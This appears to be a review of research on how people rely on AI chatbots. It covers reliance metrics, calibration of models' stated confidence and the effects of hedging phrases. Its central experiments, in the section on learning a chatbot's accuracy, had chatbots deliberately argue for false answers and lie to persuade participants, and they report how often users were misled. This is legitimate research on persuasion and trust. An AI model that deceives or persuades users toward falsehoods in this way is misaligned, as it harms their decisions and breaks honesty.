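A silent smoke detector implies that there is no fire, but a chatbot that declines to answer implies nothing about what the answer is, so the user knows to look elsewhere. In a long reply, the user may not know this if the system leaves out only the claims it is unsure of. Requiring more confidence for each claim then makes the reply more accurate but leaves gaps that the reader cannot see. Stating the doubtful claims with a warning would avoid the gaps, provided readers interpret the warning correctly.

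### Scoring over-reliance and under-reliance

In most experiments on reliance, a person receives a recommendation and then makes a decision, a design borrowed from research on human advice. When researchers know the right answers, they can score misuse and disuse separately. Misuse (over-reliance) is the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that the person accepts, and disuse (under-reliance) is the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

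Together, the two scores separate a general willingness to accept advice from the ability to judge it. Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones over-relies heavily, and someone who accepts half of each under-relies heavily, but neither can tell good advice from bad. The formula for an alarm's sensitivity, applied with the person as the detector, gives both a d′ of zero, compared with about 1.5 for someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

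If a study reports only over-reliance, general suspicion can look like better judgement. Suppose a chatbot is right in 80 of 100 answers, and a warning label cuts acceptance of its wrong answers from 60% to 40% and of its right answers from 90% to 75%. Users now accept 8 wrong answers instead of 12, but reject 20 right ones instead of 8. The label helps only if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one. Some studies add the percentage of wrong answers accepted to the percentage of right answers rejected. Here that total would fall from 70 to 65, suggesting an improvement, although mistaken decisions rose from 20 to 28. The total is misleading because it weights the two percentages equally, when right answers are four times as common as wrong ones.

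Acceptance also counts cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. Before-and-after designs deal with this by asking people for an answer, showing them the advice and then letting them change their minds. Suppose a person's first answers match the chatbot's on 60 of 100 questions, and the person adopts its answer on 20 of the other 40. The final answers agree with the chatbot 80% of the time, but the person switched in only half of the cases where switching was possible. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

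(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice may change the behaviour researchers want to measure. This seems to have happened in Dzindolet and colleagues' study, where students looking for soldiers tended towards disuse when they answered first. Many people consult a chatbot before they have formed a view, so before-and-after experiments may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use.

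Scores of this kind can't show on their own that a person relied wrongly on a particular answer, because even a sensible way of using a chatbot lets some errors through. Comparing people's accuracy with and without the chatbot shows whether their way of using it helped overall, but accuracy could rise slightly even with a lot of both misuse and disuse.

Most of this research concerns aids that predict a label. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the few studies of reliance on language models mainly asked people to judge whether factual statements were true or false. Such experiments can show how prose affects whether people accept a verdict. They provide much less evidence about partly right answers or omissions, because the task excludes both.

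### When no answer is simply right

Much of the advice people seek has no correct answer to check it against. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who consults a chatbot to choose between two options. The chatbot may argue for both, decline to choose, or recommend one with more or less confidence. A user might find its argument convincing and still choose the other option. The final choice then suggests that the user did not rely on the chatbot, even though the chatbot may have determined which considerations the user weighed.

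Long conversations make influence harder to trace. Someone deciding whether to leave a job may ask about savings, then about how to resign, then for a draft of the letter. Each answer affects the next question, so there is no opinion formed before the advice to compare with the final one. The chatbot's answers may also have followed the user's leanings from the start, so their agreement at the end shows little about who influenced whom.

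For writing and planning, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output a person keeps, by counting edits or comparing the meaning of drafts sentence by sentence. These methods measure how much people adopt, but not whether they should have adopted it. Someone who keeps nine-tenths of a good letter may have relied on the chatbot exactly as much as they should. If a person rewrites every sentence of a report but keeps its one false figure, an edit count would show hardly any reliance, even though they relied on the chatbot where it mattered.

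They also propose judging reliance by whether people achieve what they wanted, if necessary days or weeks later. A person over-relies if they rely on the model and don't get the outcome they wanted, and under-relies if they don't rely on it and fail when only reliance would have succeeded. This makes it possible to study advice without an answer key, but it treats the two failures unequally, because a person can count as over-relying even if every alternative would have failed too. The definition can also count bad luck as misuse, since a driver who sensibly follows a good navigation aid would be over-relying whenever it picked the wrong street.

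Randomly giving only some people access to a chatbot would avoid both problems, because the average outcome for those without access estimates what would have happened to the others without it. The experiment would show whether access helped people deciding about their jobs on average, for example, but not which of them had trusted the advice too much or too little. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as helping. A person may be pleased with a decision after a week and regret it after a year, and advice can change what someone wants as well as how they pursue it.

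## Whether people learn how accurate a chatbot is

People's trust in a chatbot may fail to match its accuracy because they never learn the right answers (a lack of ground-truth feedback) or because of something about conversation itself. An experiment has to vary both to tell these causes apart, as Jones, Wong and colleagues did in the third of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

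### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and drops it into the pool (it falls). In the first experiment, students got 49% of the answers right, no better than guessing, but average confidence across the four experiments was 65%.

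Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the chatbot a track record. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers picked two questions that the participant had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong, so every chatbot agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, whatever its accuracy. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the main measure was the share of participants who switched to its answer. Some people would switch by chance, at a rate the researchers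 estimated as

(1 − c) / 2

where c is the participant's initial confidence. Someone who is 20% confident would switch 40% of the time, and someone who is 95% confident only 2.5% of the time.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt least sure about. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, 95% followed the chatbot that had always been right, 80% followed the one that had been right half the time, and 61% followed the one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

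The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or read a one-line hint that gave an answer without reasons. This time the last question was the one each student was most confidently right about (95% confidence on average). The final advice was therefore always wrong, even from an adviser with a perfect record. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer for the adviser's wrong one.

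| Advice | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

### Separate effects of feedback and conversation

With feedback, students followed the reliable adviser much more than the unreliable one, whether the advice came in a conversation or as a hint that gave only a verdict. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no statistically significant difference in either format. The failure to learn how accurate an adviser is therefore comes from missing feedback and would arise even without free-form language. Conversation also raised reliance generally. Averaged over the other conditions, 42% of students followed the adviser after a conversation and 17% after a hint.

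It is less clear whether conversation also changed how strongly reliance depended on the record. With feedback, a good record raised the share of students who followed the advice by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 points for hints. The effects were more alike in terms of odds, which a good record multiplied by about eight in conversation and about five for hints. The planned test, which used odds, found no reliable difference, but only a few students followed the unreliable hint, so the experiment could have missed a moderate one. A good record also increased how far students' confidence moved towards the adviser's answer, by 37 percentage points in conversation and 18 points with hints, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

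The 67% who followed the reliable chatbot into an error may have been acting sensibly. They had seen it give four right answers, and had seen two of their own four confident answers turn out wrong. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose a student's confident answers are right 55% of the time, and suppose that four successes lead the student to expect the chatbot to be right five times in six, which is the standard estimate for someone who started with no idea of its accuracy. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the chatbot is right with probability

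(5/6 × 0.45) / (5/6 × 0.45 + 1/6 × 0.55) ≈ 80%

so switching was a good bet that the design guaranteed would lose. After four failures the same calculation gives about 14%, which makes it much harder to defend the 21% who followed the unreliable chatbot.

Without feedback, more students followed the chatbot that had always been wrong (48%, against 21% with feedback), and fewer followed the one that had always been right (38% against 67%). The first change is a rise in misuse. The second protected students only because the final advice was false, and it would have been disuse if the chatbot had continued to give right answers.

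Even with feedback, people did not always act on what they had learned. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong chatbot's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale and the always-right one's at 4.1, yet 61% still followed the always-wrong one. Previous experience of better chatbots might partly justify following it. Someone who had seen a chatbot give 18 right answers out of 20, and then saw four errors, could still put its accuracy at 18/24, or 75%. But a system that is right 90% of the time has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting four answers in a row wrong, so the errors were also strong evidence that this chatbot was less accurate than earlier ones, and the students' ratings suggest that they had noticed.

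### When true claims persuade more than false ones

People would depend less on feedback if they could recognise a bad argument, and conversation does seem to help them do this in some circumstances. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, among students who received no feedback and disagreed with the chatbot, it persuaded 81% when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Hints showed no such advantage, persuading 25% when they were right and 32% when they were wrong. Unlike a bare verdict, the chatbot's extra words gave students something to test.

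This advantage depended on how sure people already were. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones when participants were 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point more persuasive when they were 50% confident. People who consult a chatbot because they are unsure would therefore be persuaded by its false claims almost as much as by its true ones.

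Some of the advantage may have arisen because the chatbot didn't always follow its instructions. It abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations where it had to argue for a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where it had to argue for a right one. Nearly half of these reversals involved one puzzle, about when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day ten. The right answer is day nine, and when the chatbot had to defend day five, it gave up 54% of the time. The right answer was also usually the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. Models may argue better for the answers they would give anyway, and if so, a model that had learned a falsehood could defend it just as persuasively.

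Students who resisted a chatbot's false claims did not become warier of it. In the final conversation without feedback, they followed it about as often as other students followed the reliable chatbot. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

### Trust that starts high

The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the chatbot more as it gave correct answers. But in the first conversation of the fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it. The figure was 90% after four right answers, which was not a significant increase, and 55% after two right and two wrong. However, most of GPT-5's claims in the first conversation were true, compared with half in the last, so a fairer comparison starts from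 74%. The rise to 90% is then barely significant. A good record probably increased reliance a little, and a mixed record reduced it by more.

This asymmetry does not require any bias against advisers that make mistakes. Suppose a person's starting estimate of an aid's accuracy is p₀ and carries as much weight as S earlier answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the estimate should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

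If p₀ is 80% and S is 10, four right answers raise the estimate to 86% and four wrong ones lower it to 57%. The wrong answers change it more because trust that starts high has more room to fall than to rise. Algorithm aversion is the stronger claim that people penalise a machine's errors more than they should, and these results do not establish it for chatbots.

The fourth experiment also recruited people to act as advisers, with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Of the 123 participants who had a human adviser, 51% followed one who had always been right and 45% followed one who had been right half the time, a difference that could easily be chance. One possible reason is that human advisers often could not explain the right answers. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with about 5% for GPT-5, and some told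 participants that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Participants noticed that the better human advisers made fewer errors but did not rate them as more reliable. They seem to have judged advisers by their explanations as well as their record, and the chatbot's fluent explanations may have led participants to give its record full weight.

Several features of these experiments limit how far the results apply to ordinary use. Participants had only four conversations to learn from, all in one session, and earned nothing extra for correct answers. The first three experiments used students at one American university. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are older than the models people now use, and the researchers had told them to persuade. A chatbot that errs by accident might be easier to resist. But its errors would usually be scattered among many right answers, so its accuracy would be harder to learn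 than that of a chatbot that is always wrong.

### Learning about advisers without feedback

Earlier research on advice suggested that people can learn how accurate an adviser is without being told the right answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people quickly form a view of an adviser's reputation, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. As Jones and colleagues describe it, in one task people guessed the year of a historical event after seeing an adviser's estimate and range, and they could learn the adviser's quality without feedback. Anyone who roughly knows the date of the US constitution can learn a lot about an adviser from an estimate of 1450 or a range of nine centuries. An adviser's choice between two options reveals much less, and a chatbot can also give a plausible argument for a bad choice.

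Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested how people could learn an adviser's accuracy. On each trial, their 46 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, received advice from one of four virtual advisers, and could then change their answers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%, and participants met each about 100 times. Half of the participants received no feedback on individual answers, but the more accurate advisers still influenced them more. The difference in this group's ratings of the advisers fell just short of statistical significance.

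Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people treat agreement with their own judgement as evidence of accuracy, especially when they feel sure. If a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree on a two-option question with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The participants were right about 70% of the time, so an adviser who was 80% accurate would agree with them 62% of the time, and one who was 60% accurate would agree 54% of the time. The difference is small but detectable over many encounters, and giving more weight to confident judgements makes it clearer.

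By the same formula, a person who is right only half the time has a 50% chance of agreeing with an adviser, whatever the adviser's accuracy. Students in the chatbot experiments were right 49% of the time, and the researchers had fixed the number of agreements in advance, so the students could not learn the chatbot's accuracy this way. The results without feedback therefore apply best to questions on which the user has no reliable knowledge. An accountant who often asks a chatbot about tax could learn a good deal about its accuracy from how often it agrees with them, even without being told the correct answers. What they learn might not apply to the chatbot's answers about medicine, which the accountant knows less about.

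People can also mistake agreement for accuracy. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung made some advisers share the participant's mistakes, so that agreement and accuracy varied separately. Without feedback, participants rated the advisers who agreed with them as more competent, and their ratings did not distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Accuracy still had a small effect on how much the advice influenced them. With feedback, accuracy mattered most. A chatbot that has learned a popular misconception may therefore seem reliable to people who share it, even if it doesn't adjust its answers to match their views.

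### Bids for an imperfect AI tool

People can learn from feedback but may still respond to it only weakly. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. In each of ten demonstrations, participants saw a sketch and the prompt supposedly written for it, predicted whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The tool failed in one, three or five of the ten, and a summary at the end stated the percentage of errors.

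Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They would earn $0.50 each time it succeeded with a prompt they had written. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price drawn, not their own bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. For someone who cares only about average earnings, that is $0.50 times the probability of success.

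| Errors in ten demonstrations | Value if the tool's record continues | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

More errors led to lower bids, but bids fell by only six cents while the value of using the tool fell by 20. Taken at face value, this is poor resolution, since trust changed much less than accuracy did. Bids were also too low at every level of accuracy, which suggests disuse, and they were furthest below the tool's value when the tool was best. If prices were spread evenly between zero and 50 cents, someone who bid 27 cents for a chance worth 45 would get to use the tool 54% of the time instead of 90%, and would lose about three cents per task on average. Someone who bid 21 cents for a chance worth 25 would lose less than a fifth of a cent. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, who judged the colours of speckled images, also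 lost the most from their caution when the aid was very accurate.

A more charitable explanation is that participants bid less because they disliked risk or because their own prompts could fail even if the tool worked well. Doubts about prompts cannot explain the whole pattern, however. If each participant expected their prompts to work a fixed share of the time, bids should still have fallen by 44% between one error and five, but they fell by only 22%.

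People may also have given weight to earlier experience of AI. Suppose they counted that experience as ten trials with seven successes, and expected their own prompts to be good enough 68% of the time. The updating formula then gives success rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, which correspond to bids of 27, 24 and 20 cents. These assumptions are invented to fit the data, but they show that sensible people could have made almost exactly the bids Anthis and colleagues observed, so the bids alone cannot establish that people underused the tool.

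Anthis and colleagues also expected failures on simple diagrams to deter people more than failures on complex ones, but average bids, at $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, were not significantly different. In a questionnaire, though, people who had seen the tool fail on easy tasks lowered their expectations of AI more, so the type of error may have affected their attitudes without much changing what they would pay. Neither prose nor missing feedback can explain the weak response to errors, because the tool produced diagrams and participants saw every result in the demonstrations.

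### Slow updates and expectations that carry over

Beliefs about a chatbot may also carry over from one kind of question to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The system's accuracy differed by task. In each of 30 trials, participants chose whether to use the system's answer, learned whether the answer was right, and estimated how likely the system was to be right in future.

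Participants revised these estimates in the right direction, but on average by only about half as much as the updating formula recommends. When someone finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher, they tended to start the next with one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational, and it could mislead people in this study because accuracy differed between tasks. However, some carry-over is reasonable if systems good at one task tend to be good at others, so low functional specificity is an error only when people generalise further than the evidence supports.

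When the same three researchers reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), they found that 67% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback. The rest changed by about 95% of the recommended amount, compared with an average of 49% across all estimates. Many people may have taken in the feedback but not bothered to move a slider for a small change. For example, someone whose estimate of 80% carries the weight of ten earlier answers should raise it by less than two points after a right answer and lower it by about seven after a wrong one. Consistent with this explanation, estimates were more likely to change when the outcome was more surprising. *Learning to Trust* (2026) similarly found that when an AI states its confidence, people learned most from the outcomes that revealed most about how that confidence related to its accuracy.

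Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalise from a single answer. They fitted models to people's changes of belief and used them to predict further changes. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change what someone expected of a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change what they expected in arithmetic. A right answer to a basic question about colour did little to change expectations for advanced chemistry, while a wrong answer was more likely to change them. People therefore generalise according to how related and how difficult the questions seem to them, which may be a poor guide to where a language model fails.

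Telling people how accurate an AI is may not be enough to replace this learning. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants given information about the accuracy of an AI's recommendations had somewhat better beliefs about it, but revised their own judgements in much the same way as participants without the information.

### Studies of longer use

Studies outside the laboratory cover longer periods, but they seldom record whether the AI was right. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students using the coding assistant Copilot. Almost half reported more trust after a first session, and 17% reported less. After extended use, reports of falling trust became more common. This fits the idea that trust starts high and errors reduce it. Programmers do get feedback on errors, because faulty code often fails when they run it. But without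 a measure of Copilot's accuracy, we cannot tell whether the decline was a correction of misuse or the beginning of disuse.

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found that university students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more. The study was correlational, so use may have increased trust, or people who trusted it may have used it more. Students' trust was highest for coding and summarising, where they can often check the result, and among the lowest for producing citations, which ChatGPT was known to get wrong. This suggests that students distinguished to some extent between what ChatGPT does well and what it does badly. But those who trusted its citations also tended to trust it most overall, which Bouyzourn and Birch interpret as automation bias. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field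 study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts' trust in an AI grew over time even though they recognised its flaws. Their trust seems to have depended on the AI's consistency and transparency as well as its performance.

Trust does not always start high either. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students who could consult ChatGPT during a 30-minute quiz showed low trust in it overall and rarely changed their approach effectively in that time. They may have underused it, but the analysis did not separate appropriate from inappropriate reliance. Nobody had instructed the chatbot to win an argument, which may be one reason these students were harder to persuade than those who used GPT-4.5.

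## How a chatbot's expressions of confidence affect reliance

Users who never learn whether a chatbot was right could still rely on it appropriately if each answer came with an accurate indication of how likely it was to be right. They could follow the answers marked as likely to be right and check or ignore the others. Wickens and Colcombe's red and amber alerts were a simple version of this. A chatbot can indicate its confidence with a number, a label or a colour, but in ordinary use it mostly does so with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Readers also take cues from features of the prose that may be unrelated to accuracy, such as its length.

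### Calibrated confidence and telling right answers from wrong ones

The usual measure of calibrated confidence (the match between an aid's stated confidence and its accuracy) is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

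ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers at 99% confidence, of which 90 are right, and 100 at 85%, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 9 and 25 percentage points, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 17 points.

Even when a chatbot's ECE is low, its confidence may not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence does no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The table compares three imaginary chatbots that each get 150 of 200 questions right.

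| Chatbot | Stated confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 100 answers (90 right), 60% on the rest (60 right) | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 75% on all 200 answers (150 right) | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 99% on 100 answers (90 right), 85% on the rest (60 right) | 17 points | 0.70 |

Suppose a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, so that following an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. People using A follow only the 90% answers and gain 90 − 2 × 10 = 70 units. People using B, which expresses the same confidence in every answer, can only follow everything and gain 150 − 2 × 50 = 50. People who take C's numbers at face value also follow everything and gain 50, but anyone who has learned how often C is right at each level of confidence can gain 70. Feedback on whether answers were right can therefore make up for poor calibration, but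 not for confidence that is the same on every answer.

### How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were underconfident on fairly easy science and reading questions and overconfident on hard logic puzzles. In one set, the models guessed how long a person of a given sex and age would live and estimated the probability that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, their average confidence was 34%, but the true probability, calculated from life tables, was less than 10%.

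People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that arises whenever confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. A user who takes a chatbot's stated confidence at face value will tend to rely too much on its answers to hard questions (misuse) and too little on its answers to easy ones (disuse). The five models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated on the life-span questions, with an average expected calibration error of 3.7 points, against 15 for the other six.

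Newer models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of at least 90%. In the test's "buried" condition, 118 of its 123 answers were in that range. Those answers had an average confidence of 98%, but only 81% were right. Only one of the five answers with lower confidence was right, but the other four were just a small share of the model's 26 errors in that condition. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely and was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition.

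Some models are underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models by Brier score, the average squared difference between their stated probabilities and the outcomes (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, which could lead its users to reject good answers.

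More accurate models are not always better calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) collected confidence ratings at several points while two models worked through the same 300 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than a model with 32 billion parameters, but its calibration error was 25 points, about twice the smaller model's.

A chatbot's confidence can be somewhat informative even on unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, then attempted the 87 that survived an audit. Its ratings distinguished moderately well between the conjectures it settled and those it didn't (AUC 0.71).

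Models' confidence ratings can look excellent on easier questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. The ECE was 4.8 points for Sonnet and 2.9 for DeepSeek, and both AUCs were above 0.93, although each model made only eight or nine errors. However, rewording the request for a confidence rating moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence cut-off, even though the answers themselves were kept fixed.

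They also had DeepSeek attach a confidence figure to each claim in short biographies, which might help readers use the correct parts of a partly right answer. Claims that Wikipedia supported averaged 92% confidence, and those it contradicted averaged 83%. Only five claims were contradicted, but a reader who trusted every claim rated 80% or higher could easily have accepted some of them.

### What models know and what readers think they know

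Researchers obtained all these figures by asking for them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how much confidence ordinary prose conveys by comparing models' internal confidence with the trust of people who read their explanations. For multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 assigned to its chosen option. For short trivia answers, it was the probability that GPT-4o mini assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false. All three models are now several generations old.

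The 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's internal confidence. The first group read explanations in the model's usual style. The second read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. The researchers then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match that confidence. The same two measures apply to readers, with their trust in each answer replacing stated confidence.

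| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the model's internal confidence | 10 points | 15 | 14 |
| ECE of readers' trust, usual explanations | 26 | 29 | 17 |
| ECE of readers' trust, matched wording | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| AUC of the model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers' trust, usual explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC of readers' trust, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

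Readers given the models' usual explanations generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions evenly across levels of internal confidence, so hard ones were unusually common. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger set of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed badly overconfident. The choice of questions cannot explain the result with PaLM 2, which did about equally badly on both sets, or readers' difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones (their low AUC). The models had information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations did not convey.

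Matching the wording to internal confidence helped on both measures. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three phrases to get the best results from the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the ECE 20 points, still better than with the usual explanations. The instruction to sound unsure could also change an explanation's content. In one case, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts stuck together after a collision have the same velocity, but when prompted to explain briefly why it was not sure, it endorsed a different answer.

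Better-calibrated trust did not lead to better decisions. When participants gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Wording matched to the model's confidence helped people see which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to give better ones. It would be more useful to someone who could look up the right answers.

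### Length as a false cue

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. With GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the phrase about confidence, in about nine words. Readers trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least. Yet longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

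In signal detection terms, greater length lowered readers' threshold for accepting an answer without improving their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It would therefore increase misuse by people who trust a chatbot too much and reduce disuse by people who trust it too little.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be one source of the problem. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. The models may therefore learn to write explanations that are more convincing than their underlying confidence justifies. Alternatively, Steyvers and colleagues propose that once a model has selected an answer, it generates whatever text best fits that answer. They did not test either explanation.

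These results separate the effect of language from the effect of missing feedback more clearly than most. Readers benefited from matched wording without needing a track record, because it gave them useful information with each answer that the usual prose left out.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) measured this for several introductory phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". A hedge that makes almost everyone reject an answer can easily cause disuse, because an uncertain answer may still be better than the person's own guess. For example, someone who would otherwise guess at random among four options, with a 25%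 chance of being right, should accept an answer that is 40% likely to be right.

An early experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging on harder questions that people could investigate for themselves. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw AI answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, half of them wrong, while the fourth had no AI. One group saw only answers without hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

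People who saw first-person hedges answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% of those who saw answers without hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges got 68% right, which was not significantly different from either group. People with no AI did best, at 74%. Nearly all of them searched the internet, while fewer than a fifth of those who saw unhedged AI answers did.

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so the accuracy figures translate directly into rates of misuse and disuse.

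| What participants saw | Gave the AI's wrong answer | Rejected the AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only plain answers | 67% | 12% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 56% | 8% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48% | 11% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52% | 17% |
| No AI (same answers reached unaided) | 35% | 22% |

Hedging therefore reduced reliance on both right and wrong answers. It reduced reliance on wrong answers more, even though the researchers had placed the hedges at random, regardless of whether an answer was right. This was probably because the hedges prompted people to check. In the first-person group, 34% said they had searched the internet themselves after a hedged answer, compared with 23% after a plain one. Skitka's students, by contrast, had ignored the word "Verify" when it appeared beside every directive.

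Whether a hedge helps overall depends on how often the hedged answers are right. The first-person hedge prevented 8.4 mistakes per 100 wrong answers and caused 3.0 per 100 right ones. If the two mistakes are equally serious, the hedge helps only when fewer than 8.4 / (8.4 + 3.0), or about 74%, of the hedged answers are right. For the impersonal hedge, the limit is about 57%. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the limits rise to about 93% and 87%. The estimates behind these limits are imprecise, but they show why a warning that helped when half the answers were wrong could do harm on a much more accurate chatbot. Such a chatbot would need to hedge only its more doubtful answers.

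Frequent hedging may also make people less willing to use the system at all. Participants who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the AI at 2.9 on a five-point scale, against 3.3 for those who saw only plain answers. Their reluctance was reasonable because the AI was wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, the same reluctance would be disuse, and a study that measured only the answers people chose to read would miss it.

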